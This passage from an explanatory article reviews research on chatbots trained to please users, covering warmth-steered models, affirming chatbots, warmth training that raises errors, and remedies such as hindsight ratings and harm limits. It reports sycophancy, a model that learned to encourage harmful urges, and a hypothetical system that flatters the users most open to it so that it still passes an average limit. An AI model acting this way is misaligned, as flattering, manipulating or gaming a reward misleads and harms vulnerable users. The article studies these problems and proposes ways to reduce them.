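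The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting different amounts of a "steering vector", a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. At one end of the range, the chatbot was formal and distant. At the other, it joked, claimed experiences of its own, disclosed more about itself over time and showed interest in the user. Rapport-building systems use much the same behaviors. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings are on scales from 0 to 100, and health is in standard deviations (SD).

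| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People enjoyed the friendly versions and rated them as more engaging, but most of that advantage faded, while people came to like the distant versions more. A company that tested both for one day would have overestimated the lasting difference in appeal almost threefold. After a month, there was no detectable benefit to health.

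More warmth was not always better, either. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate setting, and people liked the most intense version less.

In the attachment results, sadness at parting grew over the month while people felt less understood. For 23% of participants, this sadness increased as they liked the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern. A system judged by whether users come back would then look more successful just as those users were enjoying it less.

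Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of chatbots' agreement with users rather than their friendliness. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. The researchers chose topics where simple approval might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one.

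That is a small effect. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a random person from the neutral group would report more satisfaction than one from the affirming group about 56% of the time. People did not spend less time with others, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, although the team had registered it in advance.

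Satisfaction probably dropped because people compared their friends with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the affirming group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The affirming chatbot may have made friends seem less understanding, even though they hadn't changed.

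This bears on the assumption that a system doesn't change the user who judges it. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, compare the problem to adaptive preferences, in which people come to want whatever their circumstances offer. They argue that a chatbot can change what feels natural to someone, including what that person notices and misses. Someone who once valued a friend's blunt advice might come to find it merely unpleasant, and then sincerely endorse the chatbot that changed their taste. The three-week study fits this account but doesn't establish it, because a small change in satisfaction doesn't show that users' values changed.

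In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI report a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with text or voice chatbots. The chatbot version and type of conversation that the researchers assigned had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and contact with other people.

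Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. They chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked more, or talking more may have made people lonelier. Either way, a system rewarded for usage would have received the most reward from the participants who tended to do worst.

### Warmth that costs accuracy

In Cheng's experiments, a warm style did not make advice more harmful to people's judgement. It may still be hard to train a model to be warm without making it more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies.

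The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions with known answers. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap was 11 points. It was largest, at 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness, and these users may have been the ones who most needed accurate answers.

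To check whether training in general was the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' shorter replies explained little of the difference between their error rates and the originals'. Warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

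A possible explanation is that warmth and tact often accompany avoiding contradiction in human writing, and the models learned them together. Skilled therapists and teachers can disagree kindly, which suggests that warmth can be separated from avoiding contradiction. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and leave open whether either would work.

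### From behavior to the reward behind it

None of these experiments trained a chatbot on a social reward. Cheng's team and the three-week study used chatbots designed to agree or disagree. Kirk and colleagues altered a model's internal activity, and the warmth study trained models to imitate text. The experiments show how certain behaviors affect people, or how learning a style affects accuracy, but not whether a reward produces those behaviors or to what extent.

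Rewarding heart reactions from users made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and reward models often prefer agreement to correction. In work by Williams and colleagues, a model trained with simulated users learned to encourage harmful urges. But the researchers didn't follow real users in any of these cases to see whether their lives got worse. The argument that social rewards harm people combines two sets of results from different systems.

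The size of the harm depends on how much more often a social reward makes a chatbot side with the user. In the live conversations, users who talked with an endorsing chatbot were about half a point less willing to make amends than those who talked with a disapproving one. If a social reward raised the share of conversations in which a chatbot sides with the user from 50% to 60%, and the effect were proportional, average willingness would fall by only 0.05 points. That change would be too small to notice in one person, but it could add up over hundreds of millions of users.

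The missing experiment would randomly assign people to a model trained with a social reward or the same model trained without it, then check months later whether, for example, they had followed through on a debt plan.

### Asking again later

One remedy still relies on the user's rating but collects it later, when the user knows more. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues showed evaluators the likely consequences of a chatbot's advice before asking them to rate it. Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so a language model simulated them. For example, a shopper might rate an assistant highly for promising that a television had a certain feature, then find out that it didn't and give a new rating, which is the one used in training.

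The researchers tried this for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Models trained on these hindsight ratings served people better than models trained on immediate ratings, in simulation and in evaluations by people. They also did better on general tests of truthfulness. This is encouraging for advice whose results are quick and easy to see, but the effects of a chatbot's advice on a marriage, for example, are much harder to simulate.

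A reward could also combine ratings from both times. Suppose that a reassuring debt adviser gets 5 stars today and 1 star later from clients who discover the truth, while clients who never discover it still give 5. An honest adviser gets 3 today and 5 later. If k is the weight on the later rating and p is the share of clients who find out, the average rewards are

reassurance = 5 − 4kp

honesty = 3 + 2k

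Honesty earns the higher reward when k, the weight on the later rating, exceeds 1/(1 + 2p), where p is the share of clients who find out the truth. If every client finds out, the later rating needs more than a third of the weight. If one in five does, it needs more than 71%. Designers would then have to rely mostly on the rating that takes longest to arrive, and hope that the clients with the largest debts still answer the survey.

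Delaying the ratings doesn't solve every problem. Relationship-seeking chatbots still had a 4-point advantage in the twentieth session of Kirk and colleagues' study, so even a reward based only on late ratings would have favored them, although they produced no gain in health. And if a system has changed what a person values, the person's later judgement will reflect the changed values.

### Scoring the whole conversation

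Another remedy rewards a reply for where the conversation ends up, so a clarifying question that annoys the user slightly can still earn credit.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulated how a conversation might continue after each candidate reply and scored the reply by the results. The score included how well the system did the task and how much effort it required of the user. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, a reduction that a reward for engagement would have penalized.

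Tasks such as writing a document suit this method because the result exists by the end of the conversation. The debt adviser's client ends the conversation calm and with no questions left, but that doesn't show whether the advice helped. RLVER, described earlier, would have the same weakness because it rewards the simulated user's final mood. Scoring the whole conversation helps with advice only if the score includes something besides the client's reaction, such as whether the client now knows when the next payment is due.

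### Limits that praise can't buy off

In a weighted sum such as Meta's, enough praise can make up for any amount of harm. The alternative is to maximize the social reward only among policies that meet a fixed standard:

maximize social reward, subject to harm ≤ limit

Training usually subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward and raises the penalty for as long as harm exceeds the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues did this in *Safe RLHF* (2023), using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. After three rounds of training, people rated the small language model as both more helpful and less harmful. The result supports the method, but it doesn't show how well the method would work if the reward were hearts or smiles instead of helpfulness.

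A limit on the average still leaves room for abuse. In the made-up example at the start, small talk led to success 85% of the time and flattery 60%. If the designers require a success rate of at least 80%, a policy that always flatters fails, however heavily they weight rapport. But a policy that flatters in one conversation out of five and makes small talk in the rest averages exactly 80% and passes. If the system can select which users to flatter, it may select those most open to flattery. Likewise, a rule that at most 2% of conversations may be harmful would permit a system to harm every vulnerable user, if they account for 2% of conversations.

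Limits on harm therefore have to apply to particular groups or, better, to each conversation. The measure of harm also has to detect subtle cases, which automated judges often missed in Williams and colleagues' experiments. For example, a limit on false statements would not stop a debt adviser who says nothing false but never mentions the unopened letters.

Some developers let users choose a chatbot's personality, which respects their autonomy and is easy to offer. But this is unlikely to protect people from flattery, because most people in the three-way choice experiment chose flattery.

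### What companies and laws say about the target

Companies' public aims mix different kinds of success. The warmth study quotes OpenAI's goal of models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's hope that Claude can have a "warm relationship" with users. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about how long they stayed. It also said it tracked whether they returned, as a sign of usefulness. Kirk and colleagues' results make returning an ambiguous sign, at least for companionship.

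Anthropic came closest to using what a user would endorse later as the standard. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it wrote that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that what matters about people's reliance on Claude is whether they would endorse it on reflection. These statements describe how a model should behave, and a reward used in training could still encourage the opposite.

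Laws mostly regulate what a system does, whatever reward it was trained on. The European Union's AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, whether this is the system's objective or only its effect. The ban could cover a chatbot that learned from ratings to manipulate users, even if nobody intended it to. It probably wouldn't cover ordinary flattery, because the harm would not be significant enough. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as an unregulated category of harm and suggest that regulators require tests for it before a model is released.

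An early draft of California's law on companion chatbots would have required operators to prevent their chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use. Legislators removed that requirement, and the version in force since January 2026 instead requires measures such as protocols for conversations about suicide and reminders for minors to take breaks.
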